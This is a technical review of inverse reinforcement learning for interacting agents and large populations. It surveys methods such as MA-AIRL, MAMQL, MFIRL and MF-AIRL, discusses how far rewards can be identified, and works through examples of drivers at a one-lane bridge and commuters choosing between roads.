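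Song and colleagues also tried something close to treating the other agents as part of the environment. They trained each agent with a single-agent method while cloned copies played the other parts. In a keep-away game where all the agents faced the same kind of cloned opponent, agents trained this way scored 26.2, compared with 24.2 for plain cloning and 28.7 for the best version of MA-GAIL. The single-agent method therefore improved on cloning by less than half as much as the best version of MA-GAIL did.

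MA-GAIL doesn't give a usable reward function, because a classifier that can't distinguish the learned behavior from the experts' outputs one half for every action. Yu and colleagues wanted to recover the rewards too, and they objected that Nash equilibrium assumes agents never choose a worse action, so it describes imperfect experts poorly. In their alternative to Nash equilibrium, the agents take turns revising their actions. Each chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × its expected total reward), given the others' current actions, where λ controls how reliably the agent picks better actions. They continue until the probabilities of the joint actions stop changing.

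This gives one answer, whereas Nash equilibrium gives three. On the bridge with λ at 1, A crosses alone on 49% of mornings and B on another 49%, both wait on 2%, and they collide about once in 120,000 mornings. This pattern resembles the traffic light much more than two drivers with a settled habit, so a long record in which A always waits would be extremely unlikely. In training, though, the method scores each agent's action given what the others did. A's waiting then fits the true payoffs almost perfectly, because A waits with probability 99.998% when B crosses.

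The resulting method, MA-AIRL, did better than MA-GAIL in three simulated tasks with two or three agents. When three agents had to spread out over three landmarks, MA-AIRL scored −47.5, compared with −52.8 for MA-GAIL and −43.2 for the experts. In keep-away, its learned rewards had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true rewards, compared with 0.44 for the signals from MA-GAIL's classifiers.

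Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, could not reproduce MA-AIRL's correlations between learned and true rewards with their own implementation. They also found that learned rewards with a low correlation to the true ones could still lead agents to behave like the experts. This is expected when many rewards explain the same behaviour, so correlation is a doubtful measure of success if the aim is only to imitate.

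Jeon and colleagues were mainly concerned with the number of agents. In earlier methods, the *critic*, the network that estimates each agent's total future reward, takes in every agent's observations and actions. They replaced it with a shared critic that learns which other agents matter to each agent, so its size grows only in proportion to the size of the group. They tested the method with 8, 12 and 16 agents, half of them rovers and half towers that guide the rovers by radio. New policies trained on the method's rewards performed worse as the group grew, but at every size they did better than policies trained on MA-AIRL's rewards.

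### Newer methods

MA-AIRL is still a standard baseline, and work since 2025 has mostly tried to simplify the learning or reduce the data it needs. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent a critic that scores only its own actions, averaged over what the others are likely to do. The same calculation gave 3 − 13p for crossing the bridge and p for waiting. The averaged critic is exactly what a single agent would need if the others' policies were fixed, so an existing single-agent method can train it. The others' policies change as they learn, and the method updates all the critics together. It then finds a reward function for each agent that fits that agent's critic.

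MAMQL, the method of Haynam and colleagues, only partly avoids the multiplication of joint actions. With four cars and three actions each, an exact average over the other three cars' actions has 27 terms at every step. They instead use only the combination that occurred in the record, and accept that this estimate is biased.

MAMQL was tested on three simulated tasks, two with two agents and one with four. The experts were all computer programs. The four-agent task is a road junction where each car gets 2 points for reaching its destination and loses 4 for a collision. MAMQL averaged 1.71 there, almost the same as the expert's 1.72. The best of the other methods averaged 0.31, and a single-agent method trained separately for each car averaged −1.14. In a kitchen game where two cooks prepare soup together, the single-agent methods never finished a soup. MAMQL did, but it scored only 13.2 against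 the expert's 24.3.

In *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025) use symmetry to get more training data from each demonstration. If a group of robots on an open floor all turned by 90 degrees, sensible actions would turn by 90 degrees too. The learner can therefore rotate and reflect each recorded run to get eight versions of it, then train the classifiers of MA-GAIL or MA-AIRL on all of them. They prove that, if the task really has this symmetry, the extra data can only tighten the worst-case bound on the error in the reward.

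Their three tasks were gathering in one place, chasing faster prey, and moving in the same direction like a flock. Adding symmetry improved both older methods at every group size. These are the average scores for MA-AIRL with symmetry added (higher is better in every row):

| Task | 5 agents | 10 agents | 15 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | −28.3 | −23.1 | −29.5 | −26.0 |
| Chasing prey | −79.9 | −70.6 | −60.3 | −61.5 |
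| Flocking | 270.5 | 286.2 | 268.9 | 255.4 |

Only flocking gets steadily worse beyond 10 agents. The chase improves, but this may be only because extra pursuers make the prey easier to catch. The method also worked on real robots, with five in each task. Adding symmetry cut the cumulative distance, the measure of performance, by 13% for gathering and 17% for the chase.

All three tasks are cooperative, and the theory concerns finding one reward function under which the group's joint policy is optimal. This treats the team as a single agent with many actions, much as the central traffic controller did, so the problem of choosing between equilibria doesn't arise. Symmetry could mislead a learner at the bridge. Suppose A comes from the west and waits because drivers there customarily give way to those from the east. Rotating the record by 180 degrees produces a driver from the east who waits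 for one from the west, which never happens there, even though the payoffs are symmetric.

Many researchers have only a fixed set of recordings and no simulator for trying out new policies. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works entirely from the recordings. It represents each agent's reward as a weighted sum of learned features of the state the group arrives in. For each action an agent might take, it predicts the future totals of those features, averaged over what that agent expects the others to do. Training adjusts the predictions and weights so that the recorded actions score higher than the alternatives and predictions at successive steps agree. The method doesn't have to solve for an equilibrium, because its assumptions about strategy are all in the agents' expectations about each other.

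In three simulated games with two agents each, MA-UITD's policies earned more than those of MAMQL or MA-AIRL. One of these games shows the problem of several equilibria. Each player can collect a private gem worth 1, or the two can meet at a purple gem worth 6 to each. Half of the recorded behaviour was cooperative and half was competitive. MA-AIRL's policies collected no purple gems, so they failed to reproduce the cooperative half. Purple gems made up 45% of those collected by MA-UITD's policies and 51% of those collected by MAMQL's, though MAMQL's figure varied much more between training runs. In this game, MA-UITD's rewards had a correlation of 0.71 with the true ones, compared with 0.23 for MA-AIRL and 0.14 for MAMQL. The team that built MA-UITD ran the comparison, as is usual in this field.

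Zhang and colleagues then applied it to five pairs of real mice that had to go to the same place to get a reward. In each pair, one mouse had become the leader and the other the follower. The leaders' inferred rewards depended mainly on where they were in the arena, while the followers' rose sharply when they were close to their partners. A learner that watched only the follower might have concluded that it liked the places the leader visited, which is the same mistake as thinking that A likes to wait. The sample was small, and the researchers considered only rewards based on the animals' positions and the distance between them. They looked for rewards compatible with the behaviour and did not claim that no others would fit.

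The method also assumes that each animal knows what its partner usually does. If A waits because it mistakenly believes that B always crosses, the inferred reward will wrongly include the effect of that belief, as it did for the commuter who was wrong about the jams. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work to infer beliefs along with rewards and to handle larger groups.

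## How precisely can the rewards of interacting agents be recovered?

Suppose a learner watches the one-lane bridge for years, and every morning A waits while B crosses. The learner assumes that the drivers are in a Nash equilibrium. Each driver has four unknown payoffs, one for each joint action, and the record gives one inequality per driver:

R_A(A waits, B crosses) ≥ R_A(both cross)

R_B(A waits, B crosses) ≥ R_B(both wait)

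A's payoffs on mornings when B waits don't appear at all, and neither do B's on mornings when A crosses. *Identifiability* is the question of whether the data, however plentiful, could single out one reward function. Here they couldn't, as four games that all fit the record show (A's payoff comes first):

| | True payoffs | Harmless collisions | Shared goal | Pure rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A waits, B crosses (observed) | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 4, 4 | −1, 1 |
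| Both cross | −10, −10 | 0, 0 | −10, −10 | −2, 2 |
| Both wait | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A crosses, B waits | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 4, 4 | 1, −1 |

Under "shared goal" the drivers want exactly the same thing, while under "pure rivalry" one driver's gain is the other's loss, so the game is *zero-sum*. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) makes the same point more generally, that the rewards that fit the behaviour may not even determine whether a game is cooperative or zero-sum.

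### Every reward that fits

*Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) showed how to split the problem into one single-agent problem per agent, but found that rewards learned naively in this way could produce undesirable behaviour. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) then described all feasible combinations of reward functions, with one function per agent. A combination is feasible if no agent in any state could get a higher expected total reward by switching policy while the others keep to the observed equilibrium.

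For a *pure* equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, this condition has an explicit form. Take any joint action a in which everyone except agent i does what the equilibrium prescribes. Then

Rᵢ(s, a) = Vᵢ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′) − Dᵢ(s, a).

Vᵢ can be any function of the state. Dᵢ is what agent i loses by deviating, so it is zero if i also follows the equilibrium and can otherwise be any number from zero up. On the bridge there are no later steps, and A's true payoffs correspond to a V of 1 and a D of 11. If any other agent deviates, agent i's reward can be anything. (The formula as Freihaut and Ramponi first printed it would fix those rewards too, but their definition and their own worked example leave them free.)

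The arbitrary V leaves one number per state undetermined, as it does with a single agent. The rewards for other agents' deviations are a new and much larger source of ambiguity. With ten drivers and two actions each, a driver has 1,024 payoffs in every state, one for each combination of actions, and a pure equilibrium constrains only two of them.

Freihaut and Ramponi also worked out how errors in the learner's estimates affect the rewards it recovers. Small errors in the transition probabilities cause proportionally small errors in the rewards. Errors about the policy don't scale this way, because a learner that mistakes which action the equilibrium prescribes can get the rewards wrong by the full D.

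### Strict preferences don't settle it

With a single agent, though not in a game, the learner can avoid much of the trouble by choosing a reward under which every alternative to the expert's policy is strictly worse. Computing the best policy for that reward then recovers the expert's policy.

The "harmless collisions" payoffs satisfy both inequalities strictly, and six of the eight numbers are correct. But they also create an equilibrium in which each driver crosses with probability 3/4. Drivers who learned that equilibrium and used it on the real bridge would collide on 56% of mornings and average a payoff of −4.9 each. Either could gain 5.6 a morning by always waiting instead. This gain is the *exploitability* of the learned behaviour, the most that one agent could gain by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs.

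Freihaut and Ramponi judge recovered rewards by exploitability. They prove that in some Markov games it is of order 1/(1 − γ), even when the learner knows the observed equilibrium and the transition probabilities exactly. When γ is 0.9, this is comparable to making the largest possible one-step mistake on each of ten undiscounted steps. Because rewards are bounded, no policy's exploitability can exceed this order by more than a constant factor.

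A stricter definition would accept only rewards under which every equilibrium of the true game is still an equilibrium. In the bridge example, a month in which the drivers swapped roles would rule out rewards based on pure rivalry, but not rewards that make collisions harmless or give the drivers a shared goal. Freihaut and Ramponi propose this definition but concede that it isn't practical, since computing even one Nash equilibrium is intractable in general.

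### Randomness turns inequalities into equations

Let x be what A gains by waiting instead of crossing when B crosses, and y what A gains by crossing instead of waiting when B waits. The true values are 11 and 3. If the drivers play the equilibrium in which each crosses with probability 3/14, A must be indifferent between crossing and waiting, so 3/14 × x = 11/14 × y. The learner can infer from this that x is 11/3 times y, but not how large either is.

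Requiring exact indifference, though, means that a tiny change in behavior can sharply change which rewards are possible. Suppose B always crosses. If A always waits, x can be any number from zero up, but if A crosses one morning in a million, an exact Nash equilibrium requires x to be zero. An observer could not tell these two cases apart from any realistic record. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that, because of such jumps, no fixed amount of data is enough to estimate the feasible set in general.

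Estimation becomes possible if every action the players use has at least some minimum probability. The learner first has to see each of these actions, and it takes about 300 observations to have a 95% chance of seeing an action that is played 1% of the time. After that, the number of observations needed grows with the number of actions and with the inverse square of the error allowed. Barbara and colleagues also consider players who may fall short of their best response by a small tolerance. This softens the jumps, but halving the tolerance roughly doubles the data needed.

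### Quantal response equilibrium

A more forgiving model assumes that agents make mistakes, and make expensive ones less often. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each agent picks an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × its expected total reward), where λ again measures reliability and the expectation is over what the others actually do. Taking logarithms gives

log [P(a) / P(a′)] = λ × [Q(a) − Q(a′)],

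where Q(a) is the expected total from choosing a. Choice frequencies therefore reveal how much better one action is than another, whereas a pure Nash equilibrium reveals only which is better.

With λ at 1, the bridge has a quantal response equilibrium in which B crosses on 95% of mornings and A almost never does. B's odds of crossing are about 20 to 1. The logarithm of 20 is 3, which is exactly what B gains by crossing when A waits. A's odds give a less useful equation:

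0.95x − 0.05y = 10.3.

This is one equation with two unknowns, and more mornings with B would only make the 10.3 more precise. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the same limit holds in general. An agent's reward can be inferred from its choices only as an average over the other agents' actions. If two agents have five actions each, there are 25 payoffs per agent in each state, but only five choice frequencies from which to infer them.

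The average can also be hard to measure, because A crosses about once in 84 years. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of samples grows with the inverse fourth power of the rarest action's probability, so randomness helps only if no action is too rare.

In their experiments on simple games, rewards recovered from quantal response behaviour created no new pure equilibria and correlated better with the true rewards than those recovered from Nash behaviour. They also favour the quantal response model because they assume each game has only one such equilibrium. This is true of zero-sum games, but other games can have several unless the agents are unreliable enough. At λ = 1 the bridge game has three equilibria: the one above, its mirror image, and one in which each driver crosses 28% of the time. At λ = 0.2 it has only one, in which the drivers collide about one morning in seven. The equations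 for the rewards hold in whichever equilibrium the drivers are playing, but a learner predicting behaviour from those rewards may again have to choose between equilibria.

The value of λ is usually unknown as well. Only the product of λ and the payoffs affects behaviour, so a careful driver with little at stake looks the same as a careless driver with a lot at stake. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by fixing the overall size of the reward weights in advance and estimating λ together with their relative sizes.

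### Fewer unknowns

Reducing the number of unknowns can make the equations sufficient. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) do this for two-player zero-sum games in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*. They assume that λ is known and that the payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. If the players have m and n actions, comparing each action with a baseline gives m − 1 equations from one player's frequencies and n − 1 from the other's. All of these equations involve the same d weights, because one player's gain is the other's loss. The weights are identifiable exactly when d of the equations are linearly independent.

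If the rank is lower, the method returns a confidence set of all weights that are not too large and nearly satisfy the equations. Liao and colleagues prove that this set approaches the true feasible set, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size.

Both cases were tested on simulated games, with 1,000 to a million observations and 100 repetitions at each size. With two weights and eight equations, the estimates converged to the true payoffs at about the predicted rate. With six weights and ten equations, the estimates didn't converge, because fewer than six of the equations were independent. Even so, the behaviour computed from the wrong payoffs converged to the true behaviour.

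The same split appeared in a zero-sum Markov game with four states, five actions per player and six steps. As the sample grew from 10,000 to 100,000, the average error in predicted behaviour fell by 66%, from 0.0071 to 0.0024, which is close to the square-root rate. The error in the rewards fell by only 41%, from 2.46 to 1.44, and had nearly levelled off.

### Different partners

Now suppose A sometimes meets a third driver, C, who crosses on half of all mornings. A's frequencies with C give 0.5x − 0.5y = 4. Combined with the equation from the mornings with B, this gives x = 11 and y = 3. A few seasons with C have supplied what no number of mornings with B could. (They still can't show whether A likes it when the other driver crosses. A doesn't control that, so it never affects A's choice.)

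In a Markov game, a new partner also changes the transition probabilities an agent faces, so it can replace the second environment that Cao and colleagues needed for a single agent. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that two partners are enough to recover an agent's average reward up to a constant, if the resulting transitions differ enough and the average reward is the same with both. To recover the full reward, they assume it is a sum of separate terms, one for each agent's action. This assumption excludes the bridge example, where the reward for crossing depends on what the other driver does.

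In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, the learner is one of the players, so it can create different environments for the other player and watch the responses. It also aims to recover less than the exact reward.

Varied partners can also help to separate what an agent wants for itself from its concern for others. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model the reward of agent i in a group of n as

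Rᵢ = rᵢ + αᵢ × (average of the other members' r),

where rᵢ is the agent's *intrinsic reward*, what it wants for itself, and αᵢ is its altruism level. A level of 0 is selfish, 1 gives the others' average welfare the same weight as the agent's own, and −1 is antisocial.

Suppose A's choices show that letting B go first is worth 1 to A overall, and going first is worth 4 to B. A may enjoy waiting, or may dislike it but care about B. If w is what waiting is worth to A personally and α is the weight A gives to another agent's reward, then w + 4α = 1, which has many solutions. Suppose also that going first is worth only 2 to C, and letting C go first is worth 0 to A overall. Then w + 2α = 0, so α = 0.5 and w = −1. A dislikes waiting but lets B go first out of kindness. If going first were also worth 4 to C, the second equation would have added nothing.

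Villin and Dimitrakakis prove the general version for agents in quantal response equilibrium. If each agent appears in two groups that produce sufficiently different transitions, the data determine every altruism level exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. Having one more agent than the game has players is enough to form these groups. For a two-player game, this means observing three agents in all three pairs.

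Their preferred method first infers which policies could have produced the demonstrations. It then favours rewards under which each agent's policy is close to a quantal response to the others. They tested it on random games with 512 states, five actions and three players drawn from a pool of four agents. Every method received 200 trajectories of 1,000 steps. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the error in altruism was 0.024 when the trajectories covered all four possible groups of three, and 0.352 when they came from a single group. The error in intrinsic rewards was about one-seventh as large with four groups as with one.

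MAMQL scored 0.855 on altruism and MA-AIRL scored 3.313, but both were given only one group. Comparing the new method's own results with one group and with several is therefore a fairer test of whether varied partners help. A simpler method that assumes quantal response equilibrium scored 0.059 with one group and 0.040 with four. Additional groups helped it less than they helped the new method, perhaps because the demonstrations came from such equilibria. The simpler method was also less robust than the new one in games with four players.

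Villin and Dimitrakakis then simulated a kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom work each shift. From 1,000 trajectories they inferred what each chef wanted, then replaced one chef with an AI partner set to a chosen altruism level. They measured how far the remaining chef's total reward was from what it would have been with a partner that knew the true rewards. (Lower is better in every column.)

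| Method | Altruism error | Error in the chef's total reward |
|---|---|---|
| New method, three pairs of chefs | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| New method, one pair | 0.076 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.450 |
| Behaviour cloning | – | 0.548 |

Raising the altruism setting of the partner built from MAMQL's rewards did not help the chef and sometimes made it do worse, because the partner was acting on an inaccurate estimate of the chef's reward.

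All these agents were simulated, and the theory assumes that they know each other's intrinsic rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone, whereas people often care more about some people than others. Suppose A, who dislikes waiting as before, has an altruism level of 0.5 towards B but only 0.1 towards C. Letting C go first is then worth −0.8 to A, and the same two equations give an altruism level of 0.9, which is higher than A's true level towards either driver.

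## Can a large population be treated as one typical agent?

When 100,000 commuters each choose between two roads, the number of possible joint choices has about 30,000 digits. But if the commuters are interchangeable, only the number on each road matters. Researchers have used this to reduce the problem to a single agent, either by letting each agent see only its neighbours or by replacing everyone else with a distribution.

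### Swarms that see only their neighbours

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems*, Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2017) studied groups like a school of fish, where nobody is in charge and each member responds to those nearby. Their model, the *swarMDP*, has a number of agents, a prototype agent, a rule for how the whole swarm changes state, and a rule for what each agent observes. Every agent is a copy of the prototype, with the same actions, the same policy for choosing an action based on its observation o, and the same reward function R(o), which depends only on o. For a fish, o might be the angle between its own heading and the average heading of its neighbours.

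The agents also have to be interchangeable. If two fish swap positions and headings, they must swap observations too, and the school's future must be the same except for which fish is which.

This symmetry gives all the fish a single value function. Let V₁(s) be the expected discounted total for fish 1 when the school is in state s and every fish follows the same policy. Swapping fish 1 and fish 2 turns s into another state, σ(s), in which fish 2 is exactly where fish 1 was. So V₁(s) = V₂(σ(s)). A fish can't see s, however, so its *local value* is the average of its values over all the school states that fit its observation, weighted by their probabilities. If the starting positions don't favour any fish, the school is always as likely to be in s as in σ(s), and the two averages are equal:

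V₁(o) = V₂(o) = … = V(o).

A learner can then use a single-agent method. Šošić and colleagues adapted the one by Abbeel and Ng. To find a policy for each candidate reward, they let half the agents explore at random while the others took the best action known so far, and pooled all the agents' experience. They reduced the number of explorers to zero over 200 rounds. The procedure aims for a symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which all agents follow the same policy. They couldn't prove that it always reaches one, but it converged in all their simulations.

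A swarm also provides a lot of data, because one run with 200 agents gives 200 estimates of the same feature expectation. The estimates aren't independent, because neighbours influence each other, but the dependence weakens with distance.

The first test used 200 particles moving at constant speed in a square. In the expert swarm, each particle kept turning to the average heading of the particles within a short radius, with a random error of about 10 degrees. The learner's particles observed how far out of line they were with their neighbours and could turn by up to 60 degrees either way. The recovered reward was highest for particles in line with their neighbours, and a swarm trained on it aligned itself almost as well as the expert swarm. When Šošić and colleagues estimated the feature expectations from one particle instead of all 200, the resulting swarm was considerably less aligned,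 but it still did better than a swarm trained on a hand-written reward given only for near-perfect alignment.

The second test was a 100 by 100 grid of atoms, each with a spin of +1 or −1. Each atom observed how many of its 24 nearest neighbours disagreed with it, then kept or flipped its spin. The expert atoms adopted the majority's spin. Averaging over the whole grid again gave better results than using one atom. The recovered reward was neutral, not low, for atoms that disagreed with nearly all their neighbours, which makes sense because a single flip would bring such an atom into agreement with nearly all of them.

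In both tests the expert agents followed fixed rules and weren't maximising anything, so there was no true reward to compare with the recovered one. The reward is also more ambiguous when agents see only part of the swarm, because more rewards fit the same behaviour. Šošić and colleagues prove that if a reward makes a policy optimal for agents who see the whole swarm, it also makes that policy optimal, on average, for agents with the restricted view, but the converse doesn't hold.

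Identical agents are a strong assumption even for two drivers. A swarMDP cannot represent a one-lane bridge where A always waits and B always crosses, because drivers with the same policy and the same observation do the same thing. The method also assumes that local observations are enough to reproduce the behaviour, which may be false if a central controller directed the experts.

### Replacing the crowd with a distribution

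In a *mean-field game*, the population is so large that each agent responds only to the *mean field*, the distribution of the population over states, and has no noticeable effect on it. Commuters, for example, care about traffic on the whole motorway, not only about the nearest few cars. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and independently Minyi Huang and colleagues, developed the idea in the mid-2000s.

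Let μₜ(s) be the fraction of the population in state s at time t. An agent's reward r(s, a, μ) and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, μ) can depend on its own state, its own action and the mean field, but not on what any other particular agent does. An equilibrium is a policy π together with a sequence of mean fields that satisfy two conditions:

- **Best response.** Given the mean fields, no other policy would bring an agent a higher expected total reward.
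- **Consistency.** If everyone follows π, the population passes through exactly those mean fields:

μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ μₜ(s) πₜ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, μₜ),

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a.

In this version of the commuters' problem, the commuters themselves cause the jams. The river road always takes 20 minutes. The motorway takes 10 minutes when empty, plus 2 minutes for every 10% of the commuters who use it. If everyone expects the motorway to be empty, the best response is to use it, but then the trip takes 30 minutes and the expectation was wrong. Both conditions hold only when half the commuters take each road. Each road then takes 20 minutes, so nobody gains by switching.

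This makes the inverse problem easier in one respect. With two drivers, treating B as part of the road was risky because B might react to A. In a mean-field game, one commuter can't change the traffic, so once the learner knows the mean field, it can treat each commuter as facing an ordinary Markov decision process without that risk. Real populations are finite, but a mean-field equilibrium is approximately a Nash equilibrium when the population is large.

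### A planner or many commuters?

*Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2017) went further and treated the whole population as one decision maker. In its Markov decision process, the state is the mean field, and the action is a table that gives the fraction of people in each state who move to each other state. The reward is the average over the population. Any single-agent method then applies, regardless of the number of people.

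*Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that this reduction is valid only for a fully cooperative population. An optimal policy for the single decision maker gives a *social optimum*, the behaviour with the highest average reward, which self-interested people generally don't produce.

The commuters show the difference. With a fraction m on the motorway, the average trip takes

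m(10 + 20m) + 20(1 − m) minutes,

which is shortest when m is a quarter. A planner would keep the other three-quarters off the motorway because each extra car slows down everybody already there. A commuter choosing alone ignores that cost.

Suppose the learner is given the travel times and must infer whether commuters also like or dislike the motorway for its own sake. Let b be that liking, in minutes, and suppose its true value is zero. If the learner assumes a planner, it picks the b for which the observed m maximises the average reward, which gives b = 40m − 10. If it assumes that individuals choose for themselves, the two roads must be equally attractive, so b = 20m − 10.

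| | Commuters choose for themselves | A planner assigns the roads |
|---|---|---|
| Share on the motorway | 50% | 25% |
| Motorway time | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| River road time | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Average time | 20 minutes | 18.75 minutes |
| Inferred b, assuming a planner | 10 minutes | 0 |
| Inferred b, assuming individuals | 0 | −5 minutes |

When commuters choose for themselves, more of them take the motorway than a planner would allow, so the population-level method gives the false result that people enjoy driving on it. This error also makes the method's predictions wrong. If roadworks add 5 minutes to the river road, the true share of commuters on the motorway rises to 75%, but the method predicts 62.5%.

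Yang and colleagues' proof that the reduction works has an error near the end. It begins with the individuals' problem and ends with the planner's equation, as if the two problems were the same. They differ because individuals take the future value of each state as given when they decide where to go, while a planner has to account for how moving many people changes those values.

The table also shows the opposite mistake. If a dispatcher has assigned the roads to keep the average trip short, the population-level method is right and the individual-level method wrongly infers that drivers dislike the motorway. Chen and colleagues present their method as also suitable for cooperative populations because a social optimum is a special kind of equilibrium. Here it isn't one, because anybody on the river road could save 5 minutes by switching. The learner has to be told in advance whether the population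 is selfish or cooperative, because a 50% share on the motorway fits both selfish commuters who care only about time and a dispatcher who thinks a motorway trip is worth an extra 10 minutes.

### The population-level method on Twitter

Yang and colleagues tested their method on real people, which is rare in this field. They followed 406 Twitter users in Atlanta for 27 days and recorded, for each hour from 9 a.m. to midnight, how they were spread over 15 topics and what fraction moved from each topic to every other. The learned reward was highest when many people were on the popular topics and the rest were moving towards them.

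They then predicted the spread of users on six days held out from training, given only the starting distribution. Over the whole day, the error was 40% lower than with vector autoregression, a standard statistical method for forecasting several quantities together. For the final hour, it was 58% lower. A recurrent neural network did far worse than either method, perhaps because there were so few days of training data.

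These forecasts are good, but they are little evidence that the reward is right. To simplify the learning, Yang and colleagues used a policy with one adjustable number, which controlled how strongly people responded to differences in popularity between topics. Those differences were the model's only explanation for why anyone changed topic. They acknowledge that this choice biased the results and made the predicted movements noticeably different from the real ones.

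There is also no reason to think that Twitter users choose topics to maximise the population's average enjoyment. If people like popular topics, each newcomer makes a topic more attractive to others. A planner would count that benefit but a user wouldn't, so the population-level method would tend to underestimate how much each user cares about popularity. This bias is the reverse of the one on the motorway, where newcomers make others worse off.

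### Inferring one person's reward

Chen and colleagues' method, MFIRL, uses the records of individual agents. It first estimates the mean field by counting how often the recorded agents were in each state at each time. Holding that estimate fixed, it guesses a reward function and computes the best response to the estimated mean field, working backwards from the last step. Then it adjusts the reward to close the gap between what the recorded agents earned and what the best response would have earned. The gap is zero when the recorded policy is a best response. The learner never has to solve for a new equilibrium because it already has an estimate of the mean field that the true equilibrium produced.

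Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the true reward closes the gap. Other rewards also close it, including a reward of zero everywhere, so the proof does not establish their claim that the method is a consistent estimator of the true reward.

They compared MFIRL with the population-level method in five simulated games with 100 agents each. In three games, the demonstrations came from an equilibrium among self-interested agents. These games modelled firms investing in product quality, computer owners protecting against malware, and a population playing rock-paper-scissors. MFIRL came close to the experts in all three, while the population-level method was further off. In the other two games, the demonstrations came from a social optimum, and both methods did about as well as the experts. So the problem with cooperative commuters doesn't arise in every cooperative game.

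MFIRL needed fewer runs than the population-level method even in the cooperative games. One run with 100 agents gives MFIRL 100 trajectories, but gives the population-level method only one trajectory of the whole population. When Chen and colleagues changed the transition rules and computed new behaviour from the learned rewards, the population-level method's errors in the three competitive games were much larger than MFIRL's.

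### Agents who make mistakes

MFIRL assumes that agents always choose the best action. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) relaxes this assumption by giving each agent a bonus for randomness, as in maximum causal entropy. In the resulting *entropy-regularised equilibrium*, the consistency condition is unchanged, but agents sometimes choose worse actions, though less often than better ones.

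The bonus also makes behaviour easier to predict. Without it, commuters who respond each day to the previous day's traffic can swing back and forth forever. After a day with an empty motorway they all take it, the next day none of them do, and so on. Suppose the bonus has a weight of 10 minutes, so a road that is 10 minutes faster is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. The share on the motorway then goes from 0 to 73%, 39%, 56% and 47% over the following days, and settles at half. In general, any bonus gives each mean field a single best response, and a large enough bonus leaves only one equilibrium.

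The method, MF-AIRL, trains a classifier against the learner's policy, as MA-GAIL does, but the classifier's form lets one read off a reward function. Like MFIRL, it uses the observed mean field instead of the one that the learner's current reward would produce. A theorem shows that, with unlimited data, this simplified problem still has a solution that maximises the original, harder objective, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

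The researchers reused the five simulated games, now with imperfect experts. They learned rewards from 100 trajectories, changed the transition rules and measured how far each method's best response was from the experts' new policy. Lower is better, and the scale differs from game to game:

| Game | MF-AIRL | MFIRL | Population-level method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product quality | 0.24 | 0.78 | 1.06 |
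| Malware | 0.52 | 0.73 | 1.54 |
| Virus infection | 1.48 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 6.11 | 6.56 | 6.47 |
| Left or right | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

MF-AIRL did best every time, though by small margins in some games. In the last two games, MFIRL was no better than the population-level method, so inferring an individual's reward isn't enough if the model of the individual is wrong. The researchers also tried experts who never made mistakes, as MFIRL assumes, without changing the rules. MFIRL was then slightly closer to the experts than MF-AIRL in all five games. But MF-AIRL, which assumes some randomness, did better again when the experts were given even a tenth of the usual randomness bonus.

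### Work since 2025

Recent work has mostly looked for stronger guarantees. In *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025) consider games that never end and whose mean field has stopped changing, such as traffic that has settled into a routine. An earlier method of theirs required the reward to be a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. The new one uses a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two situations are. It bases the reward of a situation on its similarity to a set of reference situations, so the reward can take complicated shapes that nobody specified beforehand.

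The learner uses maximum causal entropy, with the extra requirement that the policy would keep the observed mean field unchanged. Anahtarci and colleagues prove that if the steps are small enough, the gradient of their objective shrinks to zero, and that any point where it is zero gives the policy they want. That policy and the observed mean field form an equilibrium under the expert's reward. The guarantee covers only the policy, and other rewards could still explain the same behaviour.

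The kernel method was tested on a simulated choice between a main road and an alternative route at four levels of congestion. The expert took the main road 85% of the time in light traffic but only 20% in heavy traffic. The kernel method reproduced this policy with an error of 0.1%, compared with 11.6% for a linear method, which still took the main road 48% of the time in heavy traffic. The linear method gave the main road the same bonus at every level of congestion, so it couldn't represent a preference that reverses as traffic gets heavier.

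This is a weak test of the kernel method, which had 12 parameters to match only four probabilities. Anahtarci and colleagues say they deliberately left combinations of route and congestion out of the linear method because including them would have allowed a perfect fit. They also set the expert's policy and mean field by hand, so there was no true reward to recover. The values they chose don't quite satisfy the consistency condition, because under the test's transition probabilities the share of drivers in heavy traffic would rise from 5% to about 8% after one step.

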